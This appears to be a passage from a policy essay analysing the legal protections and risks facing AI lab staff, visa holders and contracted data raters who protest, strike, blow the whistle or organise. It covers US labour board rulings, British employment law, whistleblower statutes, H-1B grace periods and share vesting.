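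Some facts in the advice favour Microsoft. The company took no action against the employee for launching the petition, and it tolerated many messages about Gaza, though not two that it considered offensive. It dismissed the two organisers after they ignored instructions about where to hold the event.

Under this reasoning, a group of workers that asks Google to drop a Pentagon contract would probably have no protection. The group would have a better claim if it asked for the right to refuse military work without losing pay, because it would be seeking to change its own working conditions. Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026), written by lawyers who represent employers, says that the workplace demand must be a genuine objective, not an afterthought. Organisers should therefore include that demand in the invitation. They can't just add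 a pay claim to a political protest, since the board's lawyers cite a court ruling that rejects that tactic.

Decker (2026) notes that the advice doesn't bind the board or the courts, and a lawyer quoted in McCarter's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* thought that a board under another administration might disagree with it. However, the two boards' positions might not differ much. In 2024, a Democratic-controlled board ruled that Section 7 did not protect bar staff who had joined Black Lives Matter demonstrations, according to Proskauer's *When Protesting Is Not Protected*.

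Workers can lose legal protection because of their methods, even when their aim is protected. The Supreme Court ruled in *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939) that a company could dismiss workers who had occupied its factory. American law also generally denies protection to partial strikes, in which people stay at work but refuse some of their duties. A research strike of the kind DeepMind staff discussed would probably count as one. American staff would therefore be legally safer stopping all their work, but a full stoppage would make it harder to keep safety monitoring going.

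### Replacing strikers

American employers can't dismiss people for striking lawfully, but they can often replace them permanently. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio & Telegraph Co.* (1938), the Supreme Court said a company could hire new staff to keep running during a strike and did not have to dismiss them when the strikers wanted to return. Mackay lost the case because it had refused to take back five men because of their union activity.

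Strikers whose jobs have been filled by replacements can ask to return when a suitable job becomes vacant. If they went on strike over the employer's breach of labour law, the employer must give them their jobs back, even if it has to dismiss the replacements.

The Mackay rule matters more to AI workers the faster a company can hire. Suppose 25 of the 50 engineers in the earlier examples strike, and the company hires two replacements at the end of the third month and two more each month after that. It would have replaced two strikers after three months and eight after six. A company that could fill every post within three months could replace all 25. An employer could also give some of the work to AI agents during a long strike, leaving fewer vacancies for strikers to return to.

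### The labour board in 2026

The labour board could not decide cases for about a year after President Trump removed one of its members, Gwynne Wilcox, in January 2025. It regained the minimum of three members on 7 January 2026, and in August the Senate confirmed James Macy, which gave Republicans a majority of three to one. That is enough to overturn the board's own precedents, which by tradition takes three votes. Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) reports that the board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, formerly a lawyer for employers, has listed many rulings she wants to challenge. One of those rulings requires employers to compensate people for all the direct and foreseeable financial harm of an unlawful dismissal, which can exceed lost wages.

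Carey can also refuse to prosecute a charge, and no court can review that decision. Staff can't bring a Section 7 case to the board without her office.

In June the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. In *What the Supreme Court's Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB*, Proskauer expects courts to apply the same reasoning to the labour board. Companies might then have less to fear from the board if they are on good terms with the White House, and more if they have quarrelled with it.

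In February 2026 the board also gave up a case over SpaceX's firing of engineers who had circulated an open letter in 2022 criticising its chief executive, Elon Musk. After SpaceX sued it, the board decided that the company came under a different law, written for railways and airlines, which lacks equivalent protection for joint activity (Insurance Journal's *Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX* (2026)). Musk has since merged his AI company into SpaceX, and it is unclear which law covers its AI researchers.

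### British law and the Rockstar tribunal

In Britain it is automatically unfair to dismiss people for belonging to a union or taking part in its activities at an appropriate time. Rockstar fired 31 people in Britain on 30 October 2025, and 23 of them rely on this rule in a claim brought through the IWGB, the union that later lost the recognition ballot there.

Rockstar says the workers shared confidential information on the union's Discord chat server. The server had about 350 members, including at least one person who had written about video games for the press. According to Inquisitr, senior staff told the tribunal that the company acted after finding "disparaging" comments there.

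In January 2026 the tribunal refused the claimants interim relief, an order that would have made Rockstar pay them until the full hearing. They had to show a "pretty good chance" of winning, which PC Gamer's *Judge denies interim pay for fired Rockstar employees* describes as a higher bar than the final hearing's. The ruling contained evidence for both sides. Three Canadians whom Rockstar had fired for the same reason were not union members, so union membership could not explain their dismissal. Rockstar also pointed out that some union supporters on the server had kept their jobs (TechRadar's *New ruling in Rockstar Games legal battle*). But the company had held no disciplinary hearings, some of those fired had hardly posted, and the judge saw no evidence that the posts had harmed the company.

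The full hearing opened in September, as BNN Bloomberg's *'Grand Theft Auto VI' makers face employment case in Scotland over sackings* (2026) had announced. By late November, more than a year after the dismissals, the tribunal had not ruled. Poor procedure may help the claimants, but to win on the main point they must convince the tribunal that union activity was Rockstar's principal reason for dismissing them.

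British strikers have stronger protection than American ones in one respect, because dismissing someone for taking part in a lawful official strike is automatically unfair. Since February 2026, that protection no longer expires after 12 weeks. But the dispute must be wholly or mainly about employment matters such as pay, discipline or the allocation of work. A strike for a right to refuse military work might pass that test, but a strike to end a Pentagon contract would probably fail it, and Google could ask a court to stop the strike. British employers can also refuse partial work and withhold all pay, so people on a research strike who still do half their job could lose their whole salary.

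### Contracts that silence or hold people

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and its paperwork allowed it to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and risked losing nearly $2 million. After the news site Vox published the terms, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by them. OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not take back anyone's shares.

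American labour law offers some help against such terms. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the labour board held that an employer breaks the law by offering staff severance terms that would waive their Section 7 rights, even if they don't sign. Carey has flagged this ruling as one to revisit.

Google DeepMind's lifelong non-disparagement clause was in agreements staff signed as employees, so they could not avoid it by refusing to sign an exit agreement. Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that would prevent a protected disclosure, which is a report that a worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and shows, for example, a crime or a danger to health and safety. Google therefore could not have used the clause to stop such a report, but it might have used it against a former employee who criticised a lawful contract only because they thought it immoral.

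An unenforceable clause can still frighten people who can't afford a lawyer. Dozens of DeepMind staff discussed the non-disparagement clause on an internal messaging platform in October 2026, and some posted an emoji reading "1984". Google promised not to enforce the ban and was considering a contract change for existing staff, which would protect them better because a later executive could withdraw the promise. IBTimes UK reports that new hires still can't disparage the company while they work there.

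Employers can also use non-compete clauses to keep staff from joining rivals. DeepMind has barred some British staff from joining a rival for six months after they leave, and some senior researchers for a year on full pay, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google said it used these clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests. This justification is plausible for someone who knows the design of an unreleased model. British courts enforce non-competes if they are reasonable, but California courts do not. Elsewhere in the United States, staff can expect little help from the labour board. Carey thinks non-competes generally don't affect Section 7 rights, according to Reed Smith's *NLRB Retreats on Non-Competes*.

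A non-compete weakens a worker's threat to join a rival, because the rival would have to wait to hire them. It does little against someone who wants to stop building frontier models altogether. The company loses that person's work at once and may have to pay their salary for another year, which could support them as a small strike fund would.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, shortly after OpenAI dropped its exit terms, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI, and six withheld their names, including all four current OpenAI employees. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

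They asked AI companies to accept four principles. The companies would not enforce agreements that forbade criticism over risks. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would let staff criticise them in public, as long as trade secrets were protected. They would not punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

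The letter turned Kokotajlo's private dispute into a set of demands that any lab could accept or refuse. People who had already left could sign openly on behalf of colleagues who had more to lose. But the letter's immediate effect on contracts is hard to see. OpenAI had already retreated because of the press coverage, and DeepMind's lifelong ban lasted more than two years afterwards. No frontier lab appears to have adopted all four principles.

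### What whistleblower law covers

The letter may have had more effect on legislation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, much as the signatories had asked. It also forbids frontier developers from punishing certain staff for reporting a serious danger to the authorities or to managers. But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer or an outside contractor may not qualify. The threshold is also high, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. The danger must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law separately protects reports that a company has broken SB 53.

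The European Union protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and since August 2026 this has included breaches of its AI Act. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, and staff can also go directly to the authorities. They can normally go to the press only if the authorities fail to act or the danger is urgent. The EU rules do not cover DeepMind's staff in London, but British law protects reports of dangers to health and safety even if nobody has broken a law.

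The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried again in late September to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

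Congress could also weaken the protections California staff already have. A draft package in the House would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, and one sponsor's office said it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The package includes its own whistleblower protections, so the effect on staff would depend on the final text.

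Even with better laws, an employer's motive for firing someone would still be hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, not for her objections. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and colleagues who are unsure may decide to stay quiet.

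### Dangerous or merely objectionable

Suppose three engineers go to the authorities. The first has evidence that their employer broke a federal AI law. The second thinks a model could help attackers disable hospitals, though the model is legal. The third thinks a lawful contract to sell AI to the Pentagon is morally wrong.

| What the engineer reports | California now | Under Grassley's bill | Britain |
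|---|---|---|---|
| A broken law | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| A legal but dangerous model | Only for some safety staff, and only above the SB 53 threshold | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Protected if health or safety is at risk |
| A lawful contract | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The third engineer might be able to present the objection as a safety concern. A report that a targeting system mistakes ambulances for military trucks in one test out of 20 concerns public safety, at least if the law counts people abroad. But saying that Google should not arm governments is expressing a political opinion, even if many colleagues share it.

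This limit is reasonable because if whistleblower law protected every objection to company policy, judges would have to decide political disputes, and managers could hardly discipline anyone who published confidential plans. But most of the AI workers' protests described so far were about lawful contracts, so whistleblower law would have given the participants little protection. They would need protection in their terms of employment, such as a conscience clause in a collective agreement. That clause could protect the third engineer from dismissal for refusing the work, though probably not for criticising the contract in a newspaper.

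## Who can take part and who cannot

Even when the law treats two AI workers alike, the same protest can have very different consequences for them. If a famous scientist and a junior engineer both lose their jobs over a protest letter, the scientist may have several job offers within a week, while the engineer may have to leave the country.

| Worker | What is at risk | Outside options | Leverage |
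|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrated scientist | Influence in the company, some unvested shares | Rival labs, universities, investors in a new company | High, even alone |
| Junior engineer on a US work visa | Job, right to stay, most of a share grant | Another sponsor, usually within 60 days | Low alone, higher in a group |
| Contractor who rates model answers | Work that can end without notice | Similar work at similar pay | Low, because the client can change supplier |
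| Researcher at a Chinese lab | Job, and possibly trouble with the authorities | Other Chinese labs, perhaps after a wait | Scarce skills, but few legal ways to use them |

In the earlier example of 50 engineers, someone who refused alone lost 40 points, so joining made sense only for someone at least 86% sure that enough others would join. Suppose a famous scientist on the team would lose only 15 points by refusing alone, while a colleague on a visa would lose 90. If a clear conscience is still worth 10 points, the scientist should join if at least 50% sure of success, but the visa holder only if at least 94% sure. If 20 of the 50 engineers are on visas and all of them stay out, the refusal can succeed only if 25 of the other 30 join.

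### Sixty days to find a sponsor

About two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States were educated abroad, mostly in China and India, according to the Global AI Talent Tracker from the think tank MacroPolo. Some have since become citizens or permanent residents, so the share on temporary visas must be smaller.

An H-1B holder who loses a job can usually stay for up to 60 days, or until the approved period of stay ends if that is sooner. *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Shen, 2026) explains that this grace period does not itself allow people to work, and that officials can shorten it. But a new employer can often put the person to work as soon as it files a petition, without waiting for approval. Official guidance reproduced by Temple University covers people who resign as well as those who are dismissed.

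Sixty days is not long to find a specialist job. Five weeks of interviews, one week to agree an offer and two weeks to prepare the petition would leave four days to spare. If 25 colleagues resign together and apply to the same few labs, some of them will probably run out of time.

On 11 September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security proposed abolishing the 60-day grace period, according to NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026). Workers and their families would generally lose their legal status the day after the job ended, as Mondaq's *DHS Proposes Eliminating 60-Day Grace Period For Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* explains. The department argues that a person's status should depend on the job that justified it. It also assumes that some employers will offer the vacant jobs to Americans, according to Prothom Alo's *Trump administration proposes ending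 60-day H-1B visa grace period after job loss*. Public comments closed on 10 November. The department had not issued a final rule by the end of that month, when El Cronista published *Foreign workers who lose their jobs in the U.S*, so the grace period still applied.

The change would make staff on visas much more afraid of dismissal. Striking is safer for them than resigning, because under US immigration rules joining a strike does not by itself end an H-1B holder's status. A striker's position would be less certain if the employer hired a permanent replacement.

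### How unvested shares hold people

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees come to own them in stages. A typical American grant vests over four years. A quarter of the shares vest after one year, and the rest vest monthly or quarterly over the next three.

Suppose an engineer joins with a grant worth $1.2 million that vests quarterly after the first year. If she resigns after 11 months, she gets none of it, and if she resigns after 18 months, she keeps $450,000 and gives up $750,000. If the company's value has tripled by then, the part she gives up is worth $2.25 million. Companies often add new grants each year, so leaving at almost any time means giving up unvested pay.

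A rising share price affects colleagues differently. Early employees who have already sold shares can afford to leave, while recent hires have more to lose than when they joined. At private companies, staff may be unable to sell even vested shares until management arranges a sale.

A union could try to negotiate protection against both risks, but few Americans in computing jobs belong to one, so most would have to find their own lawyer.

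### What Kenyan moderators won

Data workers rarely have shares to lose, but many have little to live on if their work stops. In 2019 Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for the contractor Sama, tried to organise a strike over pay and conditions, and Sama dismissed him. After TIME reported on the dispute in February 2022, Sama raised the pay of its lowest-paid moderators by 30% to 50%. TIME later found that Sama's labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for reading violent and sexual text for OpenAI.

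In early 2023 Sama gave up content moderation and laid off about 260 people. More than 180 moderators sued Sama, Meta and Majorel, the contractor that took over the work. They said the layoffs were unlawful and that Majorel had refused to hire them. On 1 May more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok or ChatGPT voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. Kenyan labellers later set up their own association.

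In an interim ruling in June 2023, a Kenyan judge found that Meta was the moderators' principal employer and Sama only its agent. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal decided that Meta could face trial in Kenya. These rulings were an advance because the courts looked beyond the company named on the contract. But the moderators had lost their jobs long before, and the right to sue gave them no income.

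### The raters of Google's AI

GlobalLogic, which Hitachi owns, employed raters in the United States to check and rewrite answers from Gemini and from AI Overviews, Google's search summaries. Many had master's degrees or doctorates. WIRED reported that GlobalLogic paid some of them $28 to $32 an hour, while people hired through its subcontractors got $18 to $22 for similar work. By early 2024 a group of raters had aligned itself with the Alphabet Workers Union, and its membership grew after a survey of raters, according to HR Grapevine (2025).

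In August 2025 more than 200 of these contractors lost their work in at least two rounds of layoffs. Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors* reports that one of them, Andrew Lauzon, asked why and was told only that the project was ramping down. At least two former raters complained to the National Labor Relations Board that they had lost their jobs for organising and speaking up, according to Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*. Internal documents seen by WIRED suggested that GlobalLogic was using people's ratings to automate the job. Automation could explain cuts on this scale without any retaliation, but it could also have given managers an opportunity to remove organisers.

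Raters at Appen, another Google contractor, did better at first. They campaigned with the same union, and at the start of 2023 their pay rose from about $10 an hour to about $14. A year later Google ended its contract with Appen, saying it wanted to make its supplier arrangements more efficient.

### Why subcontracting weakens bargaining

When reporters asked about the GlobalLogic layoffs, a Google spokesperson said that the raters were "employees of GlobalLogic or their subcontractors, not Alphabet". GlobalLogic sets their pay, but Google decides how much rating work to buy, at what price and for how long.

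Suppose a client pays a supplier $30 for each hour of rating. The rater gets $20, other costs take $7 and the supplier keeps $3. If the raters win another $5 an hour, the supplier loses $2 on every hour unless the client pays more. A rival that pays its raters $16 can offer the client the same work for $26 and still make $3. The raters may therefore win the raise but lose the work to the rival. Sum and colleagues contrast bargaining company by company, as is usual in America, with bargaining across a whole sector. A sector-wide wage would stop the rival from undercutting the supplier, though the client could still send the work abroad.

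Under American law, contract workers may be able to bargain with the client company as well as their direct employer. If the client controls enough of their working conditions, the labour board can treat it as a joint employer with a duty to bargain. The board treated Google this way in the case of a YouTube Music team in Austin, Texas, employed by the contractor Cognizant. The team voted 41 to 0 to unionise in April 2023, but Google refused to bargain. In early 2024 Google's contract with Cognizant ended and the team members lost their jobs. Fortune (2024) reports that the union accused both companies of retaliation, while Google said the contract had simply expired. An appeals court later set aside the order to bargain because the contract had ended and there was nothing left to bargain about.

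In another case, organisers said that most of the contractors who worked on Google Help lost their jobs while trying to unionise (Alba and Eidelson, 2023, *‘Incredibly suspicious’*). Retaliation by a client is even harder to prove than retaliation by a direct employer, because a client can nearly always give a commercial reason for changing suppliers.

Some contractors have succeeded in organising. Sum and colleagues note that Google workers employed by HCL America formed the first officially recognised tech union in the United States in 2019. They agreed a contract two years later, but with HCL rather than Google.

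### Researchers in China

A researcher at a Chinese lab may be as hard to replace as one at Google, but has fewer lawful ways to use that advantage. Every union in China must belong to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party controls, and the law does not guarantee a right to strike. An employer can stop senior and technical staff from joining a competitor for up to two years if it compensates them. Moving abroad may be difficult too. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports.

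Chinese tech workers have still acted together. In 2019 programmers used a page on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site for sharing code, to protest "996" schedules, which run from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. Several Chinese browsers blocked the page, and Microsoft employees petitioned their company to keep it online. China's supreme court declared such schedules illegal in 2021. It is unclear how much the protest contributed to that decision, and many people still work those hours.

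In China, working hours are a safer subject than the purpose of a technology the government considers strategic. Senior academics have had more room to discuss that purpose. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other prominent Chinese researchers met Western colleagues in Beijing and called for red lines in AI development. A junior engineer at DeepSeek has no comparable standing. A pledge that takes effect only if staff at Chinese labs sign would therefore depend on the people with the least protection. A meeting between senior scientists is a more realistic way to involve Chinese researchers, although it can't bring about a work stoppage.

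### What a survey found about who speaks up

In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that women and ethnic minorities raised more ethical concerns at work than others did, even though their positions are often less secure. They surveyed 217 software practitioners through Prolific, a site that pays people to answer questionnaires.

About 57% of respondents said their employer's software raised ethical issues. Of that group, 61% felt the company valued their opinions on these issues, and a quarter could rarely or never intervene. Women were more likely than men to share their views with senior colleagues and to feel valued. Black respondents were more likely than white ones to feel valued and to say their input had changed the product. People from the Global South reported more influence than those from the Global North.

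The sample can't show why, because its two largest groups were 62 white men from the Global North and 61 Black women from the Global South, which makes the effects of race, gender and country almost impossible to separate. The sample included 72 South Africans, and Olson and colleagues suggest that a tradition of communal responsibility and a more inclusive style of corporate governance may have made it easier for them to speak. Olson and colleagues also cite earlier research in which members of minorities spoke up less when a majority dominated the group. A Black woman at a company in Johannesburg may have many Black colleagues, while one at a lab in San Francisco probably has few.

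The survey also measured raising concerns, which is much less risky than striking. Telling a manager that an app does not work for blind users is usually part of the job, but refusing to build the app is not. Organisers would learn more by asking colleagues privately what they stand to lose than by guessing from their gender or nationality.

### Whose concerns reach the agenda

The people secure enough to lead a campaign usually write its demands. The best-known letters from frontier labs in 2026 were about weapons, surveillance and the pace of AI development. Academic work can favour the same group. Reis acknowledges the hidden labour of data workers but uses "AI workers" to mean only researchers and engineers.

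Data workers have other complaints. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on data workers in the United States, covers low pay, unpaid training, time pressure, sudden loss of access to work and a lack of mental health protection. It also has a section on AI's risks to society, which suggests that data workers care about more than their wages.

Pay and safety are also hard to separate. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that some raters' time for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. A rater who has half as long to check an answer about medicines will probably miss more mistakes, so the cut is a safety problem as well as a labour complaint.

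Google's own staff, too, protest more about job security than about weapons. In July 2026 more than 4,500 of them signed a petition for protection against layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*, while about 1,000 signed the letter against classified work. The union says that Google has offered voluntary exit packages to more than 70,000 people since the campaign began. But the demands TechSpot lists, such as guaranteed severance and buyouts before compulsory layoffs, would mostly help people Google employs directly.

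Staff with secure positions should arguably choose a letter's subject, because they take the visible risks and an AI system that nobody could control would harm raters as well as engineers. Some of the people who are afraid to sign may fully agree with the letter, but the organisers can't know this unless they ask. Before anyone drafts a letter, the organisers could let visa holders and contractors rank possible demands anonymously, and promise to include at least the contractors' first choice. Some staff who care only about weapons might then refuse to sign.

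### Paying for other people's risks

Strike and legal funds help low-paid workers most. A rater who earns $20 an hour loses $800 in a full week on strike, so a fund of $1 million could replace the wages of 100 raters for 12 and a half weeks. The same sum would barely cover the unvested shares of the engineer described above. A legal fund is more useful to that engineer than a strike fund, because an immigration lawyer costs far less than the shares and may help the engineer keep the right to stay in the country.

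Non-profit employers could offer jobs to people on visas who leave AI labs. Universities and non-profit research organisations can sponsor H-1B workers outside the annual cap on new visas, though not every charity qualifies. This exemption is more useful to people on other visas, such as foreign graduates in their first jobs, than to people who already hold an H-1B through a lab. Those H-1B holders normally have a place under the cap already, so any willing employer can sponsor them.

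Fees could make exemption from the H-1B cap more valuable. Caldwell (2026), in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year*, reports that the government has proposed charging about $103,000 for every petition subject to the cap. A separate $100,000 fee already exists, although a court has ruled against it and the government has appealed. Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* explains that it applies mainly to new workers outside the country and not to people who extend or change their status inside it. If the 60-day grace period ended, some recent H-1B holders might have to leave the country before a new employer could file, and the employer might then owe the $100,000 fee.

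The non-profit would also need to give the people it hired real work at a proper wage. If each researcher costs $250,000 a year, a donor could support 30 of them for $7.5 million a year. Supporting 300 who walked out together would cost $75 million a year, and the non-profit would need projects and managers for all of them almost at once.

Taking part anonymously is much less risky than taking part openly. Anonymity can protect people who sign a letter or vote, but an engineer can't strike anonymously, and a court will usually want a witness's name. It also leaves the public roles to people with secure jobs, who may then speak for everyone else.

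Clauses in employment contracts could reduce the risks before any dispute begins. Immigration officials usually count the 60-day grace period from the last day for which the employer pays wages. Ninety days' paid notice would therefore give a dismissed engineer about 150 days to find a new sponsor, and 90 even if the grace period were abolished. Officials might question, though, whether someone on long paid leave was still really employed. The signatories of the Google petition asked for a similar option, to take severance as extended paid leave. Another clause could let shares keep vesting during a strike, or vest early if the company dismissed someone without good cause. Companies would resist this strongly because they use vesting to keep people. Without a recognised union, staff have no formal way to insist.

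The Alphabet Workers Union admits both staff and contractors, so people with more job security can press Alphabet on behalf of those who have less security and little leverage of their own. In 2019 more than 900 Google employees signed a letter supporting contractors who had lost their work on Google's voice assistant. Soon afterwards Google announced that its American suppliers would have to pay at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance.

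Google dropped its requirements for contractors' pay in 2024, as the US labour board was trying to broaden its definition of a joint employer. Setting contractors' pay can count as evidence that a client is their joint employer. Engineers could refuse to work with any supplier brought in to replace contractors who had organised. This would give the contractors some of the engineers' leverage, but American law generally doesn't protect employees who refuse only part of their work, and engineers on visas would have the most to lose.
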